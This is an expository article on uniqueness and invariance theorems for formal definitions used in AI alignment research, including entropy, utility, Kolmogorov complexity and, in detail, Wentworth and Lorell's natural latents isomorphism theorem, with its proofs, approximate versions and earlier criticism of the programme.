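# Uniqueness and invariance results for AI alignment concepts

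## What uniqueness and invariance results are

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Much of its theoretical work gives mathematical definitions to ordinary words such as "power" and "agent". Most of this effort has gone into six concepts. Researchers wanted a measure of power to test the claim that a system with almost any goal might find control over its surroundings useful. They wanted a measure of impact so that they could penalize harmful side effects that nobody had thought to forbid. Optimization power would measure how strongly a process steers the world toward preferred outcomes, whatever the process is made of. Goal-directedness matters because many arguments about dangerous AI assume a system that pursues goals, and a definition would help researchers check whether a particular system does. A definition of agency would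 determine which parts of the world, or of a trained neural network, are agents. Natural abstraction is the idea that different minds looking at the same world arrive at the same concepts, and a precise version would help people judge whether they can expect to find human concepts inside an AI system.

A concept can have more than one exact definition, so two researchers could each write down an exact formula for power and disagree about which of two systems has more of it. Two kinds of theorem bear on this problem. A uniqueness result is a theorem that only one object, up to a stated equivalence, meets given conditions. An invariance result is a theorem that a quantity or verdict stays the same under a stated class of changes of description. A free choice is any input that a definition needs but its conditions do not fix.

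### "Up to" what?

The simplest cases come from measurement. In *Theory of Measurement*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes points out that the numbers for mass are unique except for the choice of unit. Pounds and grams give different numbers, but multiplying by a constant converts one to the other. Ordinary temperature scales differ in both the size of the degree and the zero point, so a temperature scale is unique only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

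A uniqueness theorem generally states that any two objects meeting certain conditions are related by some transformation in a given class. The words "up to" introduce the class. The theorem is stronger when the class is smaller, and it is trivial when the class is large enough to relate any two objects, whether or not they meet the conditions.

An invariance theorem shows that a quantity or a verdict stays the same under every redescription in a given class. For example, the claim "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not invariant under a change of temperature scale. If today is 90°F and yesterday was 45°F, the claim is true in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, a ratio of about four and a half. "Today is warmer than yesterday" is invariant, because changing between the two scales preserves the order of temperatures. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*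 remarks of this kind of example that science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

Uniqueness and invariance theorems are closely related. In *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, Suppes bases a scale's type on the proof of an invariance theorem. Once someone has proved that a scale is unique up to some class of transformations, the meaningful statements on that scale are those whose truth doesn't change under those transformations. But a definition can have either property without the other, and entropy is an example of both cases.

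### Shannon's entropy

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain a person is about an event when the person knows only the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of its outcomes. He set three conditions on such a measure, H:

1. H varies continuously with the probabilities.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H rises with n.
3. When someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the H of the whole equals the H of the first plus the H of the second, weighted by the probability that the second takes place.

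Shannon's example for the third condition has three outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can first choose between the 1/2 outcome and the other two together, which also have probability 1/2. Half of the time, one then chooses between those two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The condition therefore requires that H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½·H(2/3, 1/3).

Shannon proved that the only functions meeting all three conditions have the form

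H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is a positive constant. The proof is short. Write A(n) for the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes. A choice among sᵐ equal outcomes is the same as m successive choices among s, so the third condition gives A(sᵐ) = m·A(s). The logarithm behaves this way, and because A also rises with n, Shannon could squeeze it between neighbouring powers and show that nothing else does. Hence A(n) = K log n.

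Unequal probabilities such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be represented by six equally likely tickets, three for the first outcome, two for the second and one for the third. Drawing a ticket has an uncertainty of K log 6. Choosing the outcome first and then the ticket has a total uncertainty of H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K(½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2). The two totals must be equal, so H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) can have only one value. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

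The conditions determine the formula except for the constant K, which Shannon treats as a choice of unit. With K = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

How much this establishes depends on the conditions. The second can be dropped, since *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves a version without it and with a weaker form of continuity. The third is harder to give up and harder to justify. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recognized its crucial role and, according to *Extropy* (2011), was not convinced that anyone had found an adequate foundation for the claim that entropy is the unique measure of information. Different conditions can also single out different formulas. *Generalized Shannon-Khinchin Axioms and Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-additive Entropies* (2013) gives a uniqueness theorem for entropies that do not simply add up when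 two independent sources combine. Shannon called his theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and thought the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications.

Entropy's uniqueness does not make it invariant under every redescription. Renaming or reordering the outcomes doesn't change it, but splitting one of them does. A fair coin flip described as heads or tails has an entropy of 1 bit. If an observer also records which of two equally likely directions the coin's face points when it lands tails, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy of the same flip rises to 1.5 bits.

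Shannon extended his entropy formula to continuous quantities by analogy, replacing the sum with an integral, and found that the result depends on the coordinate system, so even a change of unit alters it. A length that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 metre has an entropy of log₂ 1 = 0 bits when measured in metres, but log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, when measured in centimetres. Differences between entropies don't change with the unit. For example, halving the range removes exactly one bit in either unit. Shannon's transmission rates and channel capacities are differences of this kind, so the dependence on coordinates did his theory little harm.

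Alternatives to Shannon's entropy illustrate the opposite case. *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) presents it alongside the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, two families with an adjustable parameter q. The Rényi entropy is log(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q), and it approaches Shannon's as q approaches 1. Every member of the Rényi family is invariant under renaming and reordering, so that invariance does not determine which one to use. The choice can change which of two sources ranks as more uncertain. Suppose one source produces a fixed symbol half of the time and otherwise one of 64 others, all equally likely, while a second source has eight equally likely symbols. Shannon's entropy is 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second, but the Rényi entropy with q = 2 is just under 2 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

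### Three quantities built from entropy

Flip a fair coin twice. Let X be the first flip and Y the total number of heads. Y is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy H(Y) is 1.5 bits.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Here only the second flip is unknown, so H(Y|X) = 1 bit. In general, H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If Y is a function of X, the conditional entropy is zero.

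Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about Y from learning X, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). In the example it is half a bit. It is symmetric, so the first flip and the number of heads carry the same amount of information about each other. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, while D(Q‖P) is infinite because P gives tails zero probability. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A one-to-one change of coordinates leaves both quantities the same because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction inside the logarithm by the same factor, as Shannon saw for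 mutual information. However, the KL divergence requires a choice of Q, which the formula does not determine.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility

A ranking of outcomes alone does not determine how much better one outcome is than another. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A utility function based on a ranking alone is therefore unique only up to an increasing transformation.

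In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained a far narrower class by letting the person compare lotteries as well as certain outcomes. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries. Second, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Third, if one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Fourth, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them. A person whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

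Suppose milk has utility 0, tea has utility 1, and the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of milk. Coffee then has utility 0.7. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences must also satisfy u(coffee) = 0.7·u(tea) + 0.3·u(milk), so choosing values for tea and milk determines the value for coffee. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome. The utility function is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, v = a·u + b with a > 0, a result stated in textbooks such as *Game Theory* (2013). Squaring the utilities would preserve the ranking of the three drinks but could change the ranking of lotteries. Coffee would fall to 0.49, below the expected utility of 0.6 for a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk, although the person prefers coffee to that lottery.

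The theorem fixes the ratios of differences in utility, so the difference between milk and coffee is 0.7 times the difference between milk and tea on every admissible scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Because the unit is arbitrary for each person separately, the theorem gives no basis for comparing different people's utilities, a limit that von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged.

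### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is defined for a probability distribution. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first printed in 1965), Kolmogorov asked how much information a single object, such as the text of *War and Peace*, contains. He doubted that it made sense to put a probability distribution over "possible novels", so he proposed measuring an object's information by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

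The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the reference machine that runs the programs, but the invariance theorem limits how much. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a short proof. If all programming languages are numbered, one machine can read e zeros, then a one, then a program p, and run p in language number e. Every program in language e has an equivalent on this machine that is e + 1 symbols longer, so the complexity of any string on the machine exceeds its complexity in language e by at most e + 1, a constant that does not depend on the string. If two machines both have this property, the complexity of a string on either one exceeds its complexity on the other by at most a constant, so their complexity measures K and K′ satisfy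 |K(x) − K′(x)| ≤ c for every string x. One can read the constant as the length of an interpreter, such as a LISP program that runs Python programs.

Not every universal machine qualifies. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that can simulate all others but accepts their programs only when they are encoded as long runs of ones, which lengthens the programs by far more than any constant.

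This theorem is both an invariance result and a uniqueness result, because the measure is the smallest of its kind up to a constant, and any two smallest measures agree up to a constant. Its weakness is that the constant can be large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes adding one exception to a machine so that a very short program triggers the long program for a chosen string. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the original machine, yet the chosen string is among the simplest on the new one. So given any two strings, we can make either one the simpler by choosing the machine. The theorem is informative only because one constant covers infinitely many strings. For a finite list of strings it is trivial, since any two finite lists of numbers differ by at most some constant.

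Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant "without explicit arbitrariness". He supposed that measurements on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which is accurate enough for a text as long as *War and Peace*. He considered the measurement meaningless for strings as short as 0110.

### Agents, rewards and states

Several alignment concepts apply to agents that act over time, which are usually modeled using a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a list of states, a list of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected total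 discounted reward that any policy can achieve from that state.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left and reach a room with a reward of 1 in one step, or go right and reach a room with a reward of 3 in two steps. Each room gives its reward once, and no rewards follow. With discount factor γ, going left is worth γ and going right is worth 3γ². If γ = 0.9, the agent should go right, and the optimal value at the fork is 2.43. If γ = 0.2, it should go left, and the optimal value is 0.2. Doubling every reward doubles the optimal value but never changes which way the agent should go, so the optimal choice is invariant to this rescaling.

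The split coin problem also arises with lists of states. Suppose a definition gives equal weight to each of the two rooms. If we describe the left room as two states, one with the lamp on and one with the lamp off, where the lamp affects nothing, equal weights now put two thirds of the total on the left room. State splitting means redescribing one state as several without changing the world, and it can change the result of any definition that counts or averages over states.

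### Four questions for a definition

The models above suggest what to ask of any formal definition of power, impact or agency.

1. What are its inputs? A formula that looks self-contained may need a prior, a list of states or a reference machine before it gives a number.
2. Which changes of description leave its verdict alone? Renaming the states is the least one could ask for. Rescaling the rewards and splitting a state are harder tests.
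3. Which free choices remain? Some are harmless, like the unit of entropy. Others, like the discount rate at the fork, can reverse the verdict.
4. Has anyone proved that the definition is the only one that meets stated conditions? For natural abstraction there is such a theorem, about hidden variables known as natural latents.

Answering yes to the fourth question does not settle the third. Conditions can allow only one formula once a prior is chosen, without restricting which prior to choose.

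## Natural latents: the proof that two of them must match

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and explain them in completely different ways, a problem made well known by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. This matters for alignment because an AI system might predict the world as well as people do without sharing their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, a concept in one agent's model must be recoverable from another agent's model, and that any two concepts meeting these conditions carry the same information. This is the strongest uniqueness result for any of the six concepts.

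### Alice, Bob and their latents

Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of die rolls or two regions of a gas. Each has a probabilistic model that explains the observations with a latent variable, or latent, a variable that nobody observes directly. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a long series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They assign the same probabilities to the numbers, but nothing in Bob's network is labelled "bias".

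Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions about the pair:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else in the world.
2. They divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
3. Each agent's latent fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

The third assumption means that each latent is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Someone who knows the mediator can't predict X₂ any better by also seeing X₁. For example, the bias of a die is a mediator between two batches of rolls. A person who doesn't know the bias and sees many sixes in the first batch should expect more sixes in the second, but a person who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

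A redund is a latent that someone could compute from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, R is a redund if R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, to the extent that any small patch of the picture is enough to tell the colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, and measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of it, so temperature is a redund. The detailed motions of the molecules in the two regions are independent given the temperature, so temperature is also a mediator. The bias of a die is also a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate.

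Both examples are only approximate, because the bias can't be determined exactly from a finite batch of rolls. The proofs are easier to follow with an exact example. Suppose a machine picks one of four colours at random and prints it on two slips of paper, then adds an independent random digit to each slip. X₁ is everything on the first slip and X₂ everything on the second.

The colour is a natural latent, because it appears on both slips and is the only thing that connects them. Other mediators include the colour together with the first digit, and the colour together with the result of an unrelated die roll. Other redunds include whether the colour is red. This isn't a mediator, because if a person knows only that the colour is not red, the first slip still helps them predict the second.

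### Why a mediator determines every redund

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redund over the same observables. Intuitively, a mediator carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A redund is information present in both, so the mediator must carry it.

The exact version has a short proof. Let M be a mediator and R a redund that takes a discrete set of values.

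1. Since R is a redund, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and both are equal to R.
2. Fix a value m of the mediator. Given M = m, X₁ and X₂ are independent. A function of X₁ is then independent of a function of X₂, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent.
3. The probability that both functions equal some value r is therefore the product of their separate probabilities. But both functions are R, so P(R = r | M = m) = P(R = r | M = m)².
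4. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Given M = m, each value of R is therefore either impossible or certain, and exactly one is certain.

So R is a function of M. In the slips example, the colour and the first digit together form a mediator, and they determine whether the colour is red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They start from a diagram in which M is the common source of X₁ and X₂. R is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so they can attach a copy of R to each. The two copies are then independent given M, which is possible only if M determines R.

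*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates the theorem into entropies. Write I(X₁;X₂|M) for the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ for someone who knows M. The theorem then follows from an inequality:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

We can derive the inequality by splitting H(R|M), the uncertainty about R given M, into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(R|X₁). The part that X₁ would remove is I(R;X₁|M), which is at most I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₂) because R can add no more than H(R|X₂) to the information already in X₂. Adding these bounds gives H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂). If M is a mediator, the first term on the right is zero. If R is also a redund, the other two are zero, so no uncertainty about R remains given M. The same inequality limits the error when the conditions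 hold only approximately.

The theorem also covers more than two observables. If they are independent of one another given M, so are any two of them, and the proof needs only two.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

Now let N be a natural latent. Because N is a redund, every mediator determines it. Any latent that explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂ therefore contains at least the information in N. Since N is itself a mediator, it is the smallest one. In the slips example, every explanation of why the slips are related must include the colour.

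N is also a mediator, so it determines every redund, which makes it the largest one. With the slips, anything a person could read off either one alone is a function of the colour.

Suppose N and N′ are both natural latents over the same observables. Since N is a mediator and N′ is a redund, N determines N′. N′ is also a mediator and N is also a redund, so N′ determines N. The two latents are therefore functions of each other, or isomorphic. This means a natural latent is unique up to a one-to-one relabelling of its values.

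Isomorphism allows more than a change between ordinary temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit are isomorphic, but so are Celsius and a list that gives every temperature its own arbitrary code number. The theorem fixes which states of the world a concept distinguishes, but not their order, their scale or how close they are to each other.

Uniqueness also depends on the strict definition of a redund. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, used a looser condition. Under that condition, a natural latent over many flips of a coin could be the coin's bias alone, or the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future day. The strict definition excludes the rainfall because it requires each observable to determine the latent.

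### What Alice can guarantee about Bob

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call this guaranteed translatability. It follows from minimality, provided Alice and Bob agree on their predictions. Alice's latent is some function f₁(X₁), and in her model it always equals f₂(X₂). Whether the two functions always agree depends only on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, which Bob shares. So f₁(X₁) is also a redund in Bob's model, and his mediator must determine it.

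*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to the die and the neural network. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the bias of Alice's die, although they might encode much else. If the researcher instead finds activations that anyone could estimate from either group of a hundred numbers, they can contain no information that the bias doesn't, and they might contain only the rate at which the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations with both properties are isomorphic to the bias, up to a small error.

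This guarantee would be useful for interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network represent, because a researcher can test both properties without knowing in advance how the network represents anything. But the researcher still has to find activations with the right properties. Also, "encode" here means only that some function recovers the bias, so Bob's network may have no separate part that corresponds to it.

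Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose that Alice's latent is a mediator, and that it is a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator Bob happens to use. Her latent must then be natural. The proof relies on two odd choices that Bob is free to make:

1. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator, because for someone who already knows X₁, seeing it again is no help in predicting X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁.
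2. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂.

A latent that is a function of each observable is a redund. Alice's latent was already a mediator, so it is natural.

The natural latent conditions are therefore the only ones that give Alice her guarantee, provided her latent is a mediator. Otherwise she could choose a constant, such as the number 7, which is a function of any latent Bob might have but explains nothing. The result also assumes that Bob's latent is a mediator. If Bob's model of the slips records only whether the colour is red, it leaves part of the dependence unexplained, and Alice can't recover the full colour from it.

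The converse also depends on Bob being allowed to use any mediator, including X₁. Real agents probably don't use a raw copy of one observation to explain another. If researchers could show that Bob's latents belong to a narrower class, Alice might get the same guarantee from weaker conditions. Wentworth and Lorell limit their claim of necessity to cases without such constraints.

The theorem also doesn't show that agents will form natural latents as concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give a plausible but informal argument that agents often will. A system that can pass only a little information between its parts has reason to represent the smallest mediator, and a system that must not rely on any single input has reason to track the largest redund.

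### When a natural latent exists

The isomorphism theorem shows that a given set of observables has at most one natural latent, up to relabelling, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the shared value of a deterministic constraint. A deterministic constraint is an equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that always holds, such as "the colour on the first slip is the colour on the second". If a natural latent exists, the equation follows from its being a redund, and the independence follows from its being a mediator. Conversely, if the variables are independent given the shared value, that value is a mediator, and it is also a redund because each variable determines it.

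Many ordinary pairs of variables fail this condition. The earlier *Natural Latents* post gives the example of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After one head, the probability of a second head is 2/3, so the flips are dependent. But all four combinations of heads and tails are possible. If f₁ of the first flip must always equal f₂ of the second, f₁(heads) has to equal both f₂(heads) and f₂(tails), and so does f₁(tails). The only redund is therefore a constant, and a constant can't explain the dependence, so no natural latent exists.

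Alice and Bob can then disagree in the way the theorem was meant to exclude. Alice might use the bias as her latent, while Bob uses the result of the first flip. Both latents are mediators, but neither agent can recover the other's.

The same reasoning applies whenever every combination of values has some chance of occurring. An exact natural latent then exists only if the variables are independent, and that latent is a constant. Suppose the machine that prints the slips mistakenly prints a random colour on one of them once in a million times. Every combination of slips is now possible, so neither the colour nor anything else is an exact natural latent. The exact theorem therefore covers very few real measurements, and its practical value depends on how well an approximate version holds.

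### The choice of X₁ and X₂

The main free choice in the theory is how to group observations into X₁ and X₂. Suppose the observations are four bits, two copies of a and two copies of b, where a and b are independent fair coin flips.

Suppose Alice and Bob put one copy of each bit into X₁ and the remaining copies into X₂. Both observables are then (a, b), and this pair is a natural latent that carries 2 bits of information. If they instead put both copies of a into X₁ and both copies of b into X₂, the two observables are independent, so the natural latent is a constant that carries no information. Other groupings give other natural latents.

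| Grouping | Natural latent | Information |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) and (a, b) | the pair (a, b) | 2 bits |
| (a) and (a, b, b) | a | 1 bit |
| (a, a) and (b, b) | a constant | 0 bits |
| four separate observables | none exists | – |

In the last row, a redund would have to be a function of *a* alone and also of *b* alone, so it could only be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the two copies of *a* are equal.

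The world and its probabilities are the same in every row. If a natural latent exists for a grouping, the theorem guarantees that it is unique for that grouping. But the amount of shared information in the four bits is undefined until someone chooses a grouping.

The natural latent is invariant under some changes of description. Alice can relabel the values of X₁ in any one-to-one way, and separately do the same to X₂, without changing the latent. Splitting states within one observable doesn't change it either. For example, if the first slip also records a private coin flip, the slip's Shannon entropy rises by one bit, but the natural latent is still the colour. The latent can change only when a redescription moves information between X₁ and X₂ or adds something that both contain.

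Wentworth and Lorell call it a crucial assumption that the agents can agree, or come to agree, on some way of dividing up the observations. They usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it. The assumption matters even for the die. A single roll reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is close to a redund only if someone first collects the rolls into large batches.

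They also suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those. But three of the four rows in the table have a natural latent, so the existence of one isn't enough to select a grouping. In a review attached to the earlier *Natural Latents*, a reader similarly complains that the posts don't explain how to separate the X variables from a general stream of data.

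The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions is also strong. Two statisticians who watched the same hundred rolls but started with different priors will usually give slightly different odds on the next roll, so the exact theorem doesn't cover them. An AI system that predicts some part of the world better than people do must disagree with them about that part. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* stresses that the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, and that they may have learned their models from different sources. The guarantee is therefore most useful for everyday matters that people already predict well, and weakest where an AI system knows much more than they do.

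### Earlier criticism of the programme

The theorem belongs to a research programme on natural abstraction that John Wentworth had been developing for several years. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the programme, wrote out formal proofs of some of its results, and listed what they thought was missing. Nate Soares, who had earlier pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published a harsher review soon afterwards. Both reviews predate the 2025 theorem.

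One complaint was that the theorems of the time described infinite limits. Wentworth's "telephone theorem", for example, identified what information survives after infinitely many steps along a chain of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that most useful concepts apply at finite distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before any signal reaches another galaxy. Soares found that a related theorem needed infinitely many variables, and he could not see how it applied to a concept such as "window", since the world contains a finite number of windows.

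Wentworth accepted this criticism and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem resolves the criticism, since it needs only two observables, each can have finitely many values, and the proof involves no limit.

The converse theorem also addresses part of the complaint about missing proofs. In 2023, the claim that the smallest mediator contains only redundant information rested on an informal argument. The theorem proves an exact version of that claim, which is that a mediator must be a redund if every other mediator determines it.

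Soares also objected to another of Wentworth's theorems, which described what follows when a small summary captures everything that a large body of data reveals about some underlying quantity. He argued that the theorem assumed most of its conclusion, because the existence of such a summary was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The 2025 paper narrows it by stating exactly when a natural latent exists, but doesn't explain why the world should so often meet that condition, even approximately.

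Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that Wentworth's definitions depended on the choice of variables. In a simple version of their example, two particles are either both at position +1 or both at −1, with equal probability. Their positions share one bit of information. But a physicist might equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass is +1 or −1, but the distance is always zero, so these two variables share no information.

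Wentworth replied that physics gives strong reasons to prefer some descriptions over others. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space as a unit, and it would be strange to use variables that mix the states of five distant regions. We can still choose how to describe each region internally, but that choice doesn't affect the result. One of the critics answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines distant particles, and doubted that every reasonable redescription breaks down into local steps.

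Wentworth's reply is strongest for objects that are well separated in space. Physicists who study how a quantum wavefunction divides into branches have similarly appealed to locality. But locality doesn't determine how large the regions should be or which of them to compare. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it takes the grouping as given.

The theorem does not address the reviewers' point about encoding. Two variables can contain the same information even though nobody can feasibly convert one into the other. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. If applying a one-to-one function of this kind to Alice's latent gives Bob's, the two latents are isomorphic, but nobody could compute Alice's from Bob's in a reasonable time. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that the theory lacked an account of representation.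 He and Lorell now claim only that translation is possible "in principle", but a translation that nobody can compute is of little use for interpretability.

Finally, Chan, Lang and Jenner worried that the programme had produced no major experiments, even though its main hypothesis was about what real minds and networks learn. Wentworth answered that he wanted to find the right concepts quickly and that his evidence was not always easy to show to others. The 2025 paper cites other researchers' findings that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. Those findings make the hypothesis more plausible, but they don't test whether the shared representations are mediators and redunds.

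## Whether the match survives noise and approximation

The isomorphism theorem tolerates small errors, such as one misprinted slip in a million, as long as each observable nearly determines the latent.

The entropy inequality that bounds H(R|M) adds up three errors, measured in bits. I(X₁;X₂|M) is the mediation error of M, and H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂) are the redundancy errors of R. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then, as Wentworth and Lorell prove,

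H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If two approximate natural latents have errors that are all at most ε, each is nearly a mediator and nearly a redund, so the inequality applies in both directions. A person who knows either latent therefore has at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other, which makes the two latents approximately isomorphic.

### A bit and its noisy copy

Suppose X₁ contains a fair coin flip A, and X₂ contains a copy B that comes out wrong 1% of the time. Someone who knows A has a little uncertainty about B:

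H(B|A) = 0.01·log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99·log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Knowing either A or B leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. If everything else in X₁ and X₂ is independent noise, A is an approximate natural latent because it is an exact mediator, X₁ determines it exactly, and X₂ leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. B is also an approximate natural latent, by the same argument with X₁ and X₂ swapped.

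The general bound allows 0.16 bits of uncertainty about B given A, because it counts the larger redundancy error twice. Keeping the two errors separate gives a bound of 0 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.08 bits, which is the true value.

If the copy is wrong 11% of the time, the redundancy error of A rises to half a bit. A constant is also a candidate, since it has no redundancy error and its mediation error is the half bit that X₁ and X₂ still share. The two candidates have the same total error, but A carries one bit of information and the constant carries none. The theorem still holds, because in this case it allows up to one bit of uncertainty about A given the constant. Approximate isomorphism is informative only when the errors are small compared with the information in the latents.

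Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is close to one half. A batch gives the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of coins are that close to one half. For those coins, the median is almost as likely to be heads as tails.

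The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

The median is a good redund but a poor mediator. By a rough calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for just under one bit. The example therefore shows how a mediator determines a redund, but it doesn't give two natural latents that match.

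### What "approximately determined" means

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as low conditional entropy, and notes in a footnote that this may differ from other senses of the phrase. The probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the entropy in bits, so low entropy guarantees a good guess. However, the entropy can be high even when the guess is rarely wrong. For example, if a guess at a million-bit string fails once in a thousand times, and the guesser then knows nothing about the string, the entropy is about 1,000 bits.

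Rare events with a large information content also cause problems when Alice and Bob only approximately agree on their predictions. A counterexample rules out the hoped-for guarantee that if their distributions are within ε of each other in KL divergence, their natural latents contain the same information about the observables up to some multiple of ε.

Let X₁ and X₂ be million-bit strings. Alice believes that the strings are identical, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are independent. Bob believes that they are independent, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are identical. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice can use X₁ as her natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, with a similarly small error. Their latents differ by a million bits, and making the strings longer increases this gap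 without increasing the divergence.

Alice expects the strings to match and Bob expects them not to, so they don't agree in any ordinary sense. The counterexample rules out a guarantee proportional to KL divergence, but not one under a stricter standard of agreement.

### Deterministic and stochastic natural latents

The natural latents described so far, exact or approximate, are called deterministic. The looser condition that allowed the rainfall in Honolulu defines a stochastic natural latent. It requires only that someone who knows one observable learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Its redundancy errors are I(L;X₂|X₁) and I(L;X₁|X₂), instead of H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂). Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because learning the second observable can't remove more uncertainty about L than remained after the first.

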